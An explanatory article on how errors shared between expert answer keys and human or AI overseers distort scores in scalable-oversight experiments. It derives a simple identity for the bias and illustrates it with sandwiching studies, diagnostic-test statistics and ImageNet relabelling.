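# Correlated errors between expert answer keys and human or AI overseers

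## Answer keys, overseers and shared mistakes

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Much of this work consists of experiments in which an overseer (a person, an AI model, or the two working together) judges whether answers to a set of questions are right. The overseer follows a protocol, a fixed procedure for reaching a verdict, such as reading a debate between two AI models or questioning an assistant in a chat window. Researchers then compare the verdicts with an answer key that experts wrote or approved. The observed score is the share of questions on which the verdicts match the key, and researchers use it to judge how promising the protocol is.

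The answer key has to come from someone other than the overseer. The experiments test whether a weaker party can judge a stronger one, and the weaker party's own confidence doesn't show whether its judgments are right. In practice, this limits the experiments to questions that experts can answer today, although researchers are mainly interested in questions that experts can't answer.

Experts also make mistakes, and some end up in the answer key. These mistakes tend to occur on hard questions and on points that many experts get wrong, where an overseer is also likely to be wrong. When an overseer makes the same mistake as the key, the answer is marked correct. Mistakes spread randomly across the questions would do little harm beyond adding noise.

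### Sandwiching

The design behind many of these experiments comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, written while she was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her opening example was GPT-3, a language model whose training text included a vast amount about symptoms and remedies. It could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people could get the best advice from such a model when its training had covered more medicine than they knew, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

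She proposed to "sandwich" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and to find ways for the first group to "reproduce the judgments" of the second. For example, people who cannot code would try to match the supervision that software engineers give a coding model. People who know little economics or physics would try to match specialists in answering long questions, and people fluent in only one of two languages would try to match bilingual speakers in training a translation model.

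The proposal was still untested when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out the full design and ran a first trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In their design, researchers first choose a task on which the model does better than typical people and worse than specialists. Non-expert participants then try to get reliable work out of the model by any means they like, including retraining it, but without any help from the experts, even from something the experts wrote earlier. Once the participants are convinced that the model performs well, the experts review its behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the cycle until they either have a method that non-experts could apply correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to check them, or can say how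 often and how badly such methods fail.

The trial relaxed this design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it. Instead of using live experts, the researchers scored participants against the published answers to multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU covers specialised subjects at school, university and professional level. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, here with a five-minute limit. Participants working with the assistant did better than either the participants or the assistant alone.

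The second relaxation is the one that matters for the answer key. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that they could measure the quality of a solution less precisely without experts. Unlike a published key, a live expert can also reconsider an unexpected answer and change the verdict.

Both versions treat the expert as an upper bound. Bowman and colleagues treat expert evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. A recent application of the design, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), describes the expert's signal as an approximate upper bound on what is achievable "under correct supervision". That condition fails on any mis-keyed question, meaning one that has a single true answer but a different answer in the key. On such a question, the score rewards reproducing the more capable group's judgments rather than finding the truth.

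In an appendix to her essay, Cotra considered what happens once models surpass every human at a task, leaving no group to form the upper layer of the sandwich. Her working assumption was that techniques that had worked in sandwiching would have a good chance of continuing to work. Under that plan, researchers choose techniques while they still have an answer key and rely on them when they no longer do. A bias in the original scoring would therefore carry over to the later stage, where nobody could detect it.

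### Where the answers come from

In the simplest case, one expert writes both the question and its answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six widely used physics benchmarks. The paper classifies three as original questions contributed by domain experts and the other three as mostly taken or adapted from existing exercises and examinations.

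Material from textbooks and past examinations can contain errors even though teachers and students have used it before. MMLU draws largely on practice tests, and when Bowman and colleagues gave its questions to people, apparently for the first time, they found recurring formatting errors that the maintainers then had to fix. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, found two wrong answers in the key of a high-school statistics examination with 25 multiple-choice questions. One concerned the order in which the question described three sampling methods. The study found no errors in the other two multiple-choice keys it checked, one from an examination for introductory college courses and one from a doctoral-level examination.

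A panel of experts is more expensive. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to repair the flawed questions in a large expert-written benchmark. Two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections for each flawed question, and another group of experts chose or combined the proposals. The researchers also used samples from several models as supporting evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws* specifically for oversight experiments. The dataset has five sets of questions, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with long worked solutions in which experts either confirm the reasoning or mark where it goes wrong. Unlike a list of correct multiple-choice letters, these annotations let researchers check whether an overseer who rejects a bad solution has found its real flaw, although the annotators can still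 be wrong.

For computer programs, the key is usually a test suite, a list of inputs with the outputs a correct program should produce. When there are many inputs, another program often supplies the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, scored 27 programs on a million inputs each by comparing them with a 28th, which they called the gold program. They had good reason to trust it, because it had already gone through several million test cases and an extensive review, but it was still a program that people had written to solve the same problem.

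### Four outcomes on one question

Take a question with two possible answers. The key is right or wrong, and so is the overseer, which gives four combinations.

| | The key lists the true answer | The key lists the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer gives the true answer** | They agree. Scored as a success, rightly. | They disagree. Scored as a failure, although the overseer is right. |
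| **The overseer gives the false answer** | They disagree. Scored as a failure, rightly. | They agree. Scored as a success, although both are wrong. |

Agreement with the key therefore counts two of the four outcomes as successes, and one of these is a shared mistake. The researchers want to know the overseer's true accuracy, the share of questions on which the overseer gives the true answer (the top row). They can observe only the share on which the overseer and the key agree (the top left and bottom right cells).

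Suppose an examination has ten such questions and its key is wrong on one of them. An overseer who answers nine correctly and shares the key's mistake on the tenth scores ten, while an overseer who answers all ten correctly scores nine. The less accurate overseer ranks first, and no one could detect this from the scores alone. The next section gives the general formula.

When a question has more than two possible answers, an overseer can miss both the truth and the key. If the true answer is A and the key lists B, an overseer who picks C is wrong and loses the point. On a mis-keyed question, only the wrong answer listed in the key earns credit. Zhai and colleagues describe AI models tested on such questions as being "rewarded for matching erroneous supervision".

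Two other defects lower scores and can look like a wrong key, but neither makes a question mis-keyed in the sense used here. A question may be too ambiguous to have a single true answer, or the key may be right and the grading faulty. Ansari and colleagues describe a rope-tension problem for which a model answered P/(3√6) and the key listed (√6/18)P. The expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit.

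Shared mistakes are also the errors that a later check is least likely to find. When a right answer is marked wrong, the disagreement stays on record and somebody may look into it, but a shared mistake is recorded as a correct answer. The checkers in *Beyond Accuracy* went back to the examination materials only for questions on which at most one model had matched the key, so a wrong key that two models had matched would have gone unchecked. On four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been marked wrong. This was a reasonable way to save the physicists' time and study why models lose points, but it excluded any mis-keyed question on which the model had matched the key even once.

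### Why mistakes coincide

The simplest reason for shared mistakes is that some questions are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a clean demonstration because the students who took part were told not to discuss the project with each other. The students, from two American universities, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs' failures had been independent, two programs would hardly ever have failed on the same input. Shared failures were substantially more common than that, and on some inputs eight programs failed.

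Knight and Leveson had expected shared mistakes. They wrote that people solving a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes even when working independently, and gave the treatment of boundary cases as an example. One condition in the specification was whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. Programmers have to decide what happens when a point lies exactly on the edge, and those who forget this case make their mistake in the same place. When the students named the parts of the task that had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar.

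The gold program could have contained such a fault too. Knight and Leveson noted that a fault common to all 28 programs would have gone undetected, but that it would only have strengthened their conclusion that programs fail together. Anyone using the gold program to measure reliability, however, would have overestimated it for every program that shared the fault.

Difficulty alone does not guarantee that two people who get a question wrong will give the same wrong answer. They must agree if the question is yes-or-no, but may well differ if the answer is a number. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from the gold program's, so two programs that failed on the same input need not have produced identical output.

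The second reason, a false belief that experts and overseer both hold, is more dangerous in this respect because it leads them to the same wrong answer. Many North Americans have heard that a baby rattlesnake is more dangerous than an adult because it cannot control how much venom it injects. In fact, baby rattlesnakes carry far less venom, adults expel more of it when they bite, and in clinical studies bites from the young are less severe. Hayes and Morris (2026) surveyed 75 firefighters, paramedics, nurses and other emergency workers in Southern California for *Are Baby Rattlesnakes More Dangerous than Adults?*, and 73.3% believed the myth. If one of those who believed it wrote the answer key to a first-aid quiz, an overseer who shared the belief would be marked right, and one who had read the venom research would be marked wrong.

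Hayes and Morris also looked at the authorities that newspaper stories cited on the subject. All 16 stories that cited university professors were correct, compared with 7 of the 15 that cited healthcare professionals and none of the 6 that cited fire or police officers. A snake specialist would probably have keyed the question correctly, but someone with a medical job title and years of handling bites might not have.

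Training does not always remove a shared misconception. In *Do medical students believe the back pain myths?*, 219 medical students did better overall than 131 members of the public matched for age and gender, but almost 60% of both groups agreed that injuries or heavy lifting cause most back pain, which the study counts as a myth. In mathematics, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many answer keys treat change at a "constant rate" as a straight line when the process is exponential. If a machine worth 100 loses value at a constant rate of 10% a year, it is worth 81 after two years, because the second year's loss applies to 90. The straight-line method gives 80, and an overseer who learned that method will agree with the faulty key.

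Neither reason requires contact between the person who writes the key and the overseer. Keeping the two apart is good practice, but it doesn't ensure that the key is accurate. A review of dental AI, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, gives the example of a specialist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray. This provides an independent reference, but such scans still miss roughly one case in ten when checked against tissue samples.

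### Errors that favour one side

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same difficulty, since they often must score a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that a test's measured accuracy is usually too low if its errors are unrelated to the reference's, but is too high if the two sets of errors coincide strongly.

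Most oversight experiments compare one protocol with another, assisted people with unassisted ones, or non-experts with experts. An imperfect answer key does not necessarily invalidate such a comparison. If its mistakes lower every overseer's score by about the same amount, the scores are all somewhat wrong but the ranking stays the same. The key can distort the comparison when there is differential misclassification, meaning that its errors affect the things being compared to different degrees.

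Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* give an idea of when to worry. With an imperfect reference, the bias in the difference between two tests, in the share of sick people that each detects and the share of healthy people that each clears, was relatively limited in a realistic setting. It became strong only when the errors of one test were closely correlated with those of the reference and the errors of the other were not. (Odds ratios, another way to express the comparison, suffered more, and did so even without correlated errors.)

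That unfavourable case is easy to imagine in AI oversight. An AI judge that learned from the same textbooks as the experts is likely to share some of their errors, and so is a non-expert who relies on such a model. An overseer who works out the problem independently, or who has better evidence than the key's author had, is less likely to share them. If one side in a debate exposes a flaw in the standard reasoning, the judge may be led to the right answer, which would be scored as wrong. The comparison of easy and hard questions has a similar problem, because if wrong keys are more common among the hard questions, they account for part of any fall in the score there. So for each experiment one has to ask whose scores rise and whose fall when the key's errors are not random, and whether the effect is large enough to change the result.

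## How shared errors change a score

Four shares are enough to work out how far a faulty key moves an overseer's score. Two of them describe the whole examination: true accuracy (a) and the key error rate (e), which is the share of questions that are mis-keyed. The other two describe only what the overseer does on the mis-keyed questions. The repeat rate (r) is the share of them on which the overseer gives the key's wrong answer, and the correction rate (q) is the share on which the overseer gives the true answer. The four combine in one identity:

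observed score = a + e(r − q)

### Deriving the identity

Split the examination into correctly keyed questions and mis-keyed ones. On a correctly keyed question the key's answer is the true answer, so an overseer who finds the truth also matches the key. Call the overseer's success rate on these questions c. They make up 1 − e of the examination, so they add (1 − e)c to the true accuracy and the same amount to the score. On the mis-keyed questions the two part ways. True accuracy gains only when the overseer gives the true answer, and the score gains only when the overseer gives the key's answer:

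a = (1 − e)c + eq

observed score = (1 − e)c + er

Subtracting the first line from the second removes c and leaves e(r − q), so the error in the score doesn't depend on how well the overseer does on correctly keyed questions. If 5% of questions are mis-keyed, and the overseer repeats 60% of the key's errors, corrects 30% and gives a third answer on the other 10%, the score is too high by 5% × (0.6 − 0.3), or 1.5 percentage points.

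Since r − q can't go above 1 or below −1, the score is never further from the true accuracy than the key error rate. An overseer who scores 85% on a key with 10% errors has a true accuracy between 75% and 95%. The gap between two overseers' scores can be wrong by up to twice the key error rate, because one score may be too high and the other too low. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived similar upper and lower limits for a classifier's true error rate when its errors are not independent of those of the person who labelled the test data.

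With two answer options there is no third answer, so an overseer who doesn't repeat a key error corrects it. Then q = 1 − r, and the identity becomes

observed score = a + e(2r − 1)

The score is too high when the overseer repeats more than half of the key's errors and too low when the overseer repeats fewer than half. At exactly half, the undeserved points and losses cancel.

Shared errors can raise an overseer's score above their true accuracy only if the overseer makes enough mistakes. If a key is wrong on ten of 100 two-option questions, an overseer who answers 96 correctly can share at most four of the key's errors, and will score at most 94%. When an overseer's error rate is less than half the key's, their score on a two-option examination is always too low. Some keys are less accurate than what they are used to measure. Cormack and Kołcz's *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground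 Truth* reports that, for email spam, labels from users or third-party adjudicators have higher error rates than the best filters.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) draws the same distinction for image and text classifiers. It calls agreement with the existing labels "original accuracy" and agreement with the labels after people have corrected them "corrected accuracy". Developers would prefer to choose models by corrected accuracy, but in practice they see only original accuracy.

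### Two protocols in the wrong order

Suppose researchers compare two oversight protocols on 100 two-option questions, and the answer key is wrong on ten of them. Overseers using protocol A give the key's wrong answer on all ten, while overseers using protocol B give it on none. The protocols do equally well on the other 90 questions.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers on the 90 correctly keyed questions | 80 | 80 |
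| True answers on the 10 mis-keyed questions | 0 | 10 |
| **True accuracy** | **80%** | **90%** |
| Matches with the key on the 10 mis-keyed questions | 10 | 0 |
| **Observed score** | **90%** | **80%** |

Protocol B is actually ten points better than Protocol A but scores ten points lower, so the researchers would adopt A. B would score higher than A if auditors found and corrected all ten wrong answers in the key.

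The key's error rate alone does not produce this result. If the errors are independent, each protocol is as likely to be wrong on a mis-keyed question as on any other. Overseers using A then repeat 20% of the key's errors and score 0.80 + 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.80), or 74%. Those using B repeat 10% and score 82%. Both scores are too low, but the order is right. Independent errors shrink the gap between two overseers by a factor of 1 − 2e, here from ten points to eight. This makes a real difference harder to detect, but a longer test can compensate. Lam and Stork also calculated, for a known rate of wrong labels and independent errors, how many noisily labelled examples are worth one perfectly labelled example. A longer test would not correct the scores in the table, because a thousand questions with the same proportions would give the same two scores.

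Most protocols will repeat some but not all of a key's errors. With two answer options, the less accurate of two protocols scores higher when its repeat rate exceeds the other's by more than the true accuracy gap divided by 2e, where e is the key's error rate. If the key has 10% errors, a true gap of ten points reverses only when the repeat rates differ by more than 50 percentage points, but a gap of two points reverses when they differ by more than ten. A gap larger than 2e can't reverse. The risk of reversal is therefore greatest when protocols perform similarly or the key has many errors.

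Errors in an answer key may distort comparisons between models less than the error rate suggests, because every model is scored against the same wrong labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) makes this argument about its own benchmark, on which language models predict how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input. The benchmark takes its answers from an automatic tool that errs on about 16% of them. A reader who therefore dismisses a lead of a few points is implicitly assuming that each model has its own set of wrong labels. The paper simulated label errors at a rate of 15% for 45 pairs of models and measured how much the difference between the two scores varied. The variation was 1.8 to 3.0 times larger when each model had a separate set of wrong labels than when both shared one set.

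The identity is consistent with this, within limits. When two models give the same answer, a wrong label affects both scores equally, so only questions on which the models differ can change the gap. But the simulation covers labels that go wrong at random, independently of anyone's mistakes. Protocols A and B are also scored against a shared key, with errors on ten questions, and their order reverses because they respond to those ten in opposite ways.

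### Hard questions and shared beliefs

The repeat rate depends on why the overseer and the expert go wrong together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically that separately written programs should be expected to fail together. For each possible input, some proportion of programmers would write a program that fails on it. Programs by two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with a probability equal to the square of that proportion. Averaged over all inputs, the rate of joint failure exceeds what independence predicts by the variance of the proportion. This variance measures how unevenly failures are spread across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

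The same reasoning applies to an expert and an overseer answering exam questions. If neither errs on the easy half of the exam and each has a 20% chance of error on each hard question, each errs on 10% of all questions. If their errors were independent across the whole exam, both would be wrong on 1% of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 20% of 20%, or 4%, of the hard half, which is 2% of the exam. The correlation comes from the difference in difficulty between the halves. If everyone had a 30% chance of error on every question, errors would be more common but still independent.

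With two options, difficulty alone is enough to make errors agree. In the example, the overseer repeats 20% of the key's errors instead of 10%, which raises the score from the 82% expected under independence to 84%, still below the true accuracy of 90%. If hard questions at worst reduce people to guessing, an overseer will be wrong on them at most half the time, so the repeat rate cannot exceed one half and the score cannot exceed the true accuracy. A two-option score can be too high only if the overseer does worse than guessing on the mis-keyed questions, which means that something must be drawing people towards the wrong answer. The myth about baby rattlesnakes does this. If a believer had written the key, an overseer drawn from the emergency workers in Hayes and Morris's survey would have repeated the error about 73% of the time.

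Hard questions can put two overseers in the wrong order even when no misconception is involved. Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions, 20 of them hard, and the answer key is wrong on half of the hard ones. An overseer who answers every easy question correctly and guesses on the hard ones has a true accuracy of 90% and, on average, a score of 90%. A second overseer who gets all the hard questions right but only 72 of the 80 easy ones has a true accuracy of 92% but a score of 82%. The scoring in this example penalizes the kind of protocol that oversight researchers hope to find, one that helps people with hard questions.

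A wrong answer key can lower an overseer's score more when a question has more options, because the overseer's wrong answers are less likely to match the key's. Eckhardt and Lee distinguished faults that make two programs fail on the same input with different outputs from faults that produce the identical wrong output. They counted both as coincident errors, because either could cause a system that takes a majority vote among its programs to fail, but an answer key gives a point only for the identical answer. Suppose that a mis-keyed question has ten options, that the overseer has an even chance of being right, and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the nine wrong options. The overseer gives the true answer half the time and the key's answer about 5.6% of the time, so the wrong key lowers the overseer's score on that question by an average of 0.44 of a point. With two options, the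 wrong key would not change the same overseer's average score.

On an examination with many options, difficulty mostly lowers scores. Scores rise only when the repeat rate exceeds the correction rate, which usually requires a shared belief. Someone who makes the straight-line mistake about a constant rate will give the key's wrong value whether the examination offers two choices, ten, or a blank space. Real multiple-choice questions fall between these cases, because question writers often pick wrong options that match common mistakes.

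Some errors in answer keys are ones that overseers would almost never repeat. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a study of faulty questions in language model tests, describes a mathematics problem whose worked solution gives the answer 6. The key gave 12 because the software that prepared it kept the last boxed expression in the solution, which was only an input to an operation. Errors like this have a repeat rate near zero, and they lower accurate overseers' scores the most. Another faulty answer in the paper, 360, came from a solution that wrongly assumed a period had ended at 11 AM, and an overseer could easily assume the same. Two keys with the same error rate can therefore distort scores very differently, depending on whether their errors are clerical slips or errors of reasoning.

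### The same problem in medical tests

Medical statisticians encountered this problem first, and by the mid-1980s they had shown that ignoring dependence between two tests biases estimates of their accuracy. In their setting, the new test corresponds to the overseer and the reference test to the answer key. Medical studies usually report sensitivity, the share of sick people the test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, rather than a single score.

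Two tests are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a person is infected, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, give reasons to doubt that this holds. Severe cases are often easier to detect, so two tests will tend to detect and miss the same patients. Tests that work by the same mechanism also tend to err together. Among healthy people, an infection with some other parasite may set off several tests at once. Any of these makes the tests conditionally dependent. With answer keys and overseers, the difficulty of a question corresponds to the severity of a case, and a shared education corresponds to a shared mechanism.

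Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* that positive dependence, in which errors coincide more often than chance would produce, can make a new test look either better or worse than it is. Positive dependence always raises agreement with the reference, but the estimated sensitivity or specificity may still be too low. Whether an estimate is too low or too high depends on how common the disease is, on the test's true sensitivity and specificity, and on how strongly the errors coincide among the sick and among the healthy. In their example, the test and the reference each detect 80% of the sick and clear 80% of the healthy, and their errors are moderately dependent. Measured sensitivity is then too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of specificity.

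If the two tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the new test appears to detect 69% of the sick when one person in ten is sick and 89% when nine in ten are, although it actually detects 80% in both cases. When the disease is rare, most people labeled sick by the reference are healthy, and the new test appears to miss a case each time it correctly clears one of them. Overall agreement is 84% in both cases, four points above the new test's true accuracy of 80%. The identity gives the same number, since the reference's error rate is 20% and the new test repeats 60% of its errors.

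*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a hypothetical example. Typhoid tests are usually judged against blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a blood sample. A positive culture is reliable, but in most clinical settings culture misses about half of the cases. The example assumes that 20% of patients have typhoid, that culture detects 50% of them with no false positives, and that a new test actually detects 80% of patients with typhoid and correctly gives a negative result for 90% of the rest.

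Picture 1,000 patients, 200 of them with typhoid. Culture is positive for 100 of the 200, and the new test for 160. If the two are conditionally independent, the new test detects 80 of the 100 culture-positive patients, and its measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. Now let the results correlate at 0.4 among the patients who have typhoid. The share of them who are positive on both tests is the product of the two sensitivities plus the correlation times a term for the spread of each test's results:

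0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48

The new test is positive for 96 of the 100 patients with positive cultures, so it seems to detect 96% of typhoid cases. It actually detects 160 of the 200, or 80%. The 96% figure is too high because it counts only patients whom culture found, and the new test does best on those patients because the two tests' errors are correlated.

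Measured specificity, by contrast, is too low. Culture is negative for 900 patients, of whom 800 don't have typhoid and 100 have typhoid that culture missed. The new test is positive for 80 of the 800 and 64 of the 100. All 144 count as false alarms, including the 64 cases that the new test correctly found, so measured specificity is 84% when true specificity is 90%.

In the example, true accuracy is 88%, the key error rate is 10%, the repeat rate is 36% and the correction rate is 64%. The identity then gives an overall score of 85.2%, which is 2.8 points too low, even though sensitivity is 16 points too high. The overall score can't be too high at any correlation, because the new test misses only 40 of the 200 typhoid patients and so can repeat at most 40 of culture's 100 errors. The same can happen in an oversight experiment that reports separately how many flawed answers the judges caught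 and how many sound answers they approved. One of those figures may be too high even though the average across the two kinds of answer is not.

Storey and colleagues repeated the exercise with a second, hypothetical reference test that correctly classifies 85% of sick people and 85% of healthy people. They calculated the measured sensitivities and specificities in the table, and the repeat rates and overall scores follow from their assumptions. The true values are 80% for sensitivity, 90% for specificity and 88% overall.

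| Reference | Correlation of errors | Repeat rate | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood culture (wrong on 10%) | None | 20% | 80.0% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Blood culture | 0.4, among the sick | 36% | 96.0% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Second test (wrong on 15%) | None | 12% | 51.0% | 87.0% | 76.6% |
| Second test | 0.4 | 42% | 66.8% | 93.5% | 85.7% |
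| Second test | 0.7 | 65% | 78.6% | 98.3% | 92.6% |

When errors are independent, the new test appears to perform very poorly against the second reference, because 120 of the 290 patients labeled sick are healthy. The overall score rises with the correlation and exceeds the true 88% once the repeat rate is above one half. In the last row, the measured sensitivity is nearly correct, but the overall score is 4.6 points too high.

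The correlations in the constructed example are assumptions. Storey and colleagues note that the correlation between real typhoid tests is largely unknown, although the accuracies of the two tests limit it. Among typhoid patients, the correlation between the new test and culture can be at most 0.5, at which the new test's measured sensitivity would reach 100%. In the real studies that Storey and colleagues pooled, DNA tests for the bacterium had a sensitivity of 96% against blood culture across 16 comparisons. The constructed example gives the same figure for a test that detects 80% of typhoid patients. The match may be a coincidence, and DNA tests may really be that good, but 96% agreement on the patients whom culture found doesn't settle the question.

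### What the identity requires

The derivation assumes that each question has one true answer, but some real examination questions have more than one. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* describes a logic question whose options C and D name the same fallacy, though the key accepts only C. In another question, the correct amount, 200 mL, appears twice among the options, and the key marks one copy right and the other wrong. The language model Qwen3-14B computed 200 mL, and the key rejected the letter it chose on all 20 attempts. An overseer who picks the rejected copy gives a true answer and loses the point, but the key's answer is also true, so the question fits neither of the identity's categories, correctly keyed or mis-keyed. Such questions are usually removed. For example, the "corrected accuracy" in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* leaves out examples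 whose true label remained unclear after human review.

A more serious limit is that researchers who have only the key can't measure r or q. They know the score and may have an estimate of e from an earlier check, but to learn how often an overseer repeats the key's errors, they must know which answers are errors. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) likewise points out that the correlation between two classifiers' errors is itself computed from the true labels.

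Without that knowledge, an evaluator would naturally assume independence, and correcting the scores on that assumption increases Protocol A's false lead from 10 points to 12.5. For two options, solving the identity for a gives a = (score − e)/(1 − 2e). Protocol A's score of 90% becomes a corrected accuracy of 100%, although its true accuracy is 80%. Protocol B's score of 80% becomes 87.5%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

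Medical corrections fail in the same way. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two standard methods in simulations where the accuracy of the reference was known. One method recovered the new test's true accuracy when errors were independent, although it could return impossible values, below 0% or above 100%, when the disease was very rare or very common. Neither method worked when the errors were clearly dependent. The two methods can also give very different results, even though both assume independence. On data from a study of a cytology test in HIV patients, with a biopsy as the imperfect reference, the uncorrected sensitivity was 65%, and the two methods changed it to 50% and to 89%.

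Another approach uses no key and infers the truth from how several judges agree and disagree. Statisticians call these methods latent class models, because a person's real condition is a hidden, or latent, variable. The simplest versions also assume independent errors. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, examined what happens when two observers make dependent errors and a third does not. The model underestimates the error rates of the dependent pair and overestimates that of the third observer, so shared mistakes raise a judge's estimated accuracy, much as they do with a faulty key. Replacing one expert's key with the consensus of several judges does not protect against errors that most of them learned.

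Specialists differ on how much correlated errors matter in practice. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated a hidden factor, such as severity, that changes how well two tests detect a disease. Ignoring the resulting dependence between the tests' errors generally caused little bias, even when the factor had a moderate effect. Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 people taking five tests and found biased estimates when they ignored dependence, and substantial bias when they treated an imperfect reference as perfect. They recommend allowing for dependence even where researchers expect little of it, because the more general model loses hardly any precision. The two findings are compatible if the dependence in a given case is modest, but researchers can't tell whether it is modest for an answer key without checking some of its answers against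 better evidence.

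## ImageNet: models that learned the labels' mistakes

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs that computer-vision researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. The usual test has 50,000 validation images, each with one label from a list of 1,000 classes, and a classifier's score is the share of images on which its first choice matches the label. Here the labels are the answer key, and the classifier takes the place of the overseer. The case is less like an oversight experiment because crowd workers, not experts, approved the labels. But several research groups have since relabelled the same images using better evidence, so we can measure how often a classifier repeats the key's errors and how often it corrects them.

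### Confirming a proposed label

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, describe how ImageNet's creators collected the labels. They took the classes from WordNet, a database of words grouped by meaning, and searched for each class name on several image search engines. The search term determined the label an image would get. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then saw a description of one class above a grid of search results and selected every image that contained an object of that class. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority selected it.

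The workers never had to choose between classes, and they didn't know what the other classes were. Someone who sees a feather boa and is asked whether the picture contains a quill may well say yes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Non-experts were also unlikely to be able to tell apart the 24 terrier breeds on the list. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the confirmation step on 10,000 validation images, also asking workers about other plausible labels. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted one of these alternatives at least as often as the ImageNet label.

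Wrong search results could therefore easily pass the check, particularly when the object resembled the one in the search term. The resulting errors follow a pattern that a classifier can learn.

### New labels for the old images

Beyer and colleagues asked whether rising ImageNet scores still meant that classifiers were getting better at recognising objects. They collected label proposals from 19 classifiers, then used 256 images labelled by five computer-vision experts to pick six classifiers whose proposals covered nearly all the correct labels. These six gave about seven proposals per image. Five raters judged each image, seeing up to eight proposals at a time and answering yes, no or maybe to each. The researchers combined the answers using a statistical model that estimates each rater's error rate. An image could have several correct labels, and they dropped the 3,163 images that were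 left with none.

To save work, they kept the old label wherever all the classifiers agreed with it, so nobody reviewed about half of the images. Any mistake that every classifier had learned survived into the new labels.

Gains on the old labels carried over less to the new labels for later classifiers than for earlier ones. Each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 of a point on the new labels in the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 in the more accurate half. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.1% on the old labels and 82.9% on the new ones, a difference of 6.8 points. For Noisy Student, the best single model in the study, the difference was only 2.2 points (88.4% and 90.6%). The old labels themselves agreed with the new ones 90.0% of the time, so by this measure Noisy Student was slightly more accurate than its answer key.

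Slower progress on the new labels doesn't establish that later classifiers were repeating wrong labels. The new scoring accepts any correct object in the picture, so a classifier that answers "desk" for an image labelled "monitor" gains a point if the picture shows both. Weaker classifiers may have gained more points this way, which would also make later progress look slower.

### Larger and smaller networks on the mislabelled images

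*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* measured the repetition directly. It first screened for errors with confident learning, an automatic method that uses a trained classifier's probabilities to estimate how often images of one class carry another's label, and flags the images on which the classifier most strongly prefers a different class. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, this method flagged 5,440 ImageNet images. Five Mechanical Turk workers, given example pictures for help, then judged whether each image showed the labelled class, the class the network preferred, both or neither.

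For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the set, fewer than three of the five workers chose the old label. A majority chose the network's class for 1,428 of these, so those images were mislabeled. The rest showed both classes or neither, or the workers reached no majority. Across ten test sets of images, text and sound, the same method found an average error rate of at least 3.3%.

Experts who spent about a minute on each image, instead of the workers' five seconds, found problems with the labels of 16% of the images that the network had not flagged. This brings ImageNet's estimated label error rate close to 20%, although more than half of the problems among the unflagged images involved pictures that showed two of the classes.

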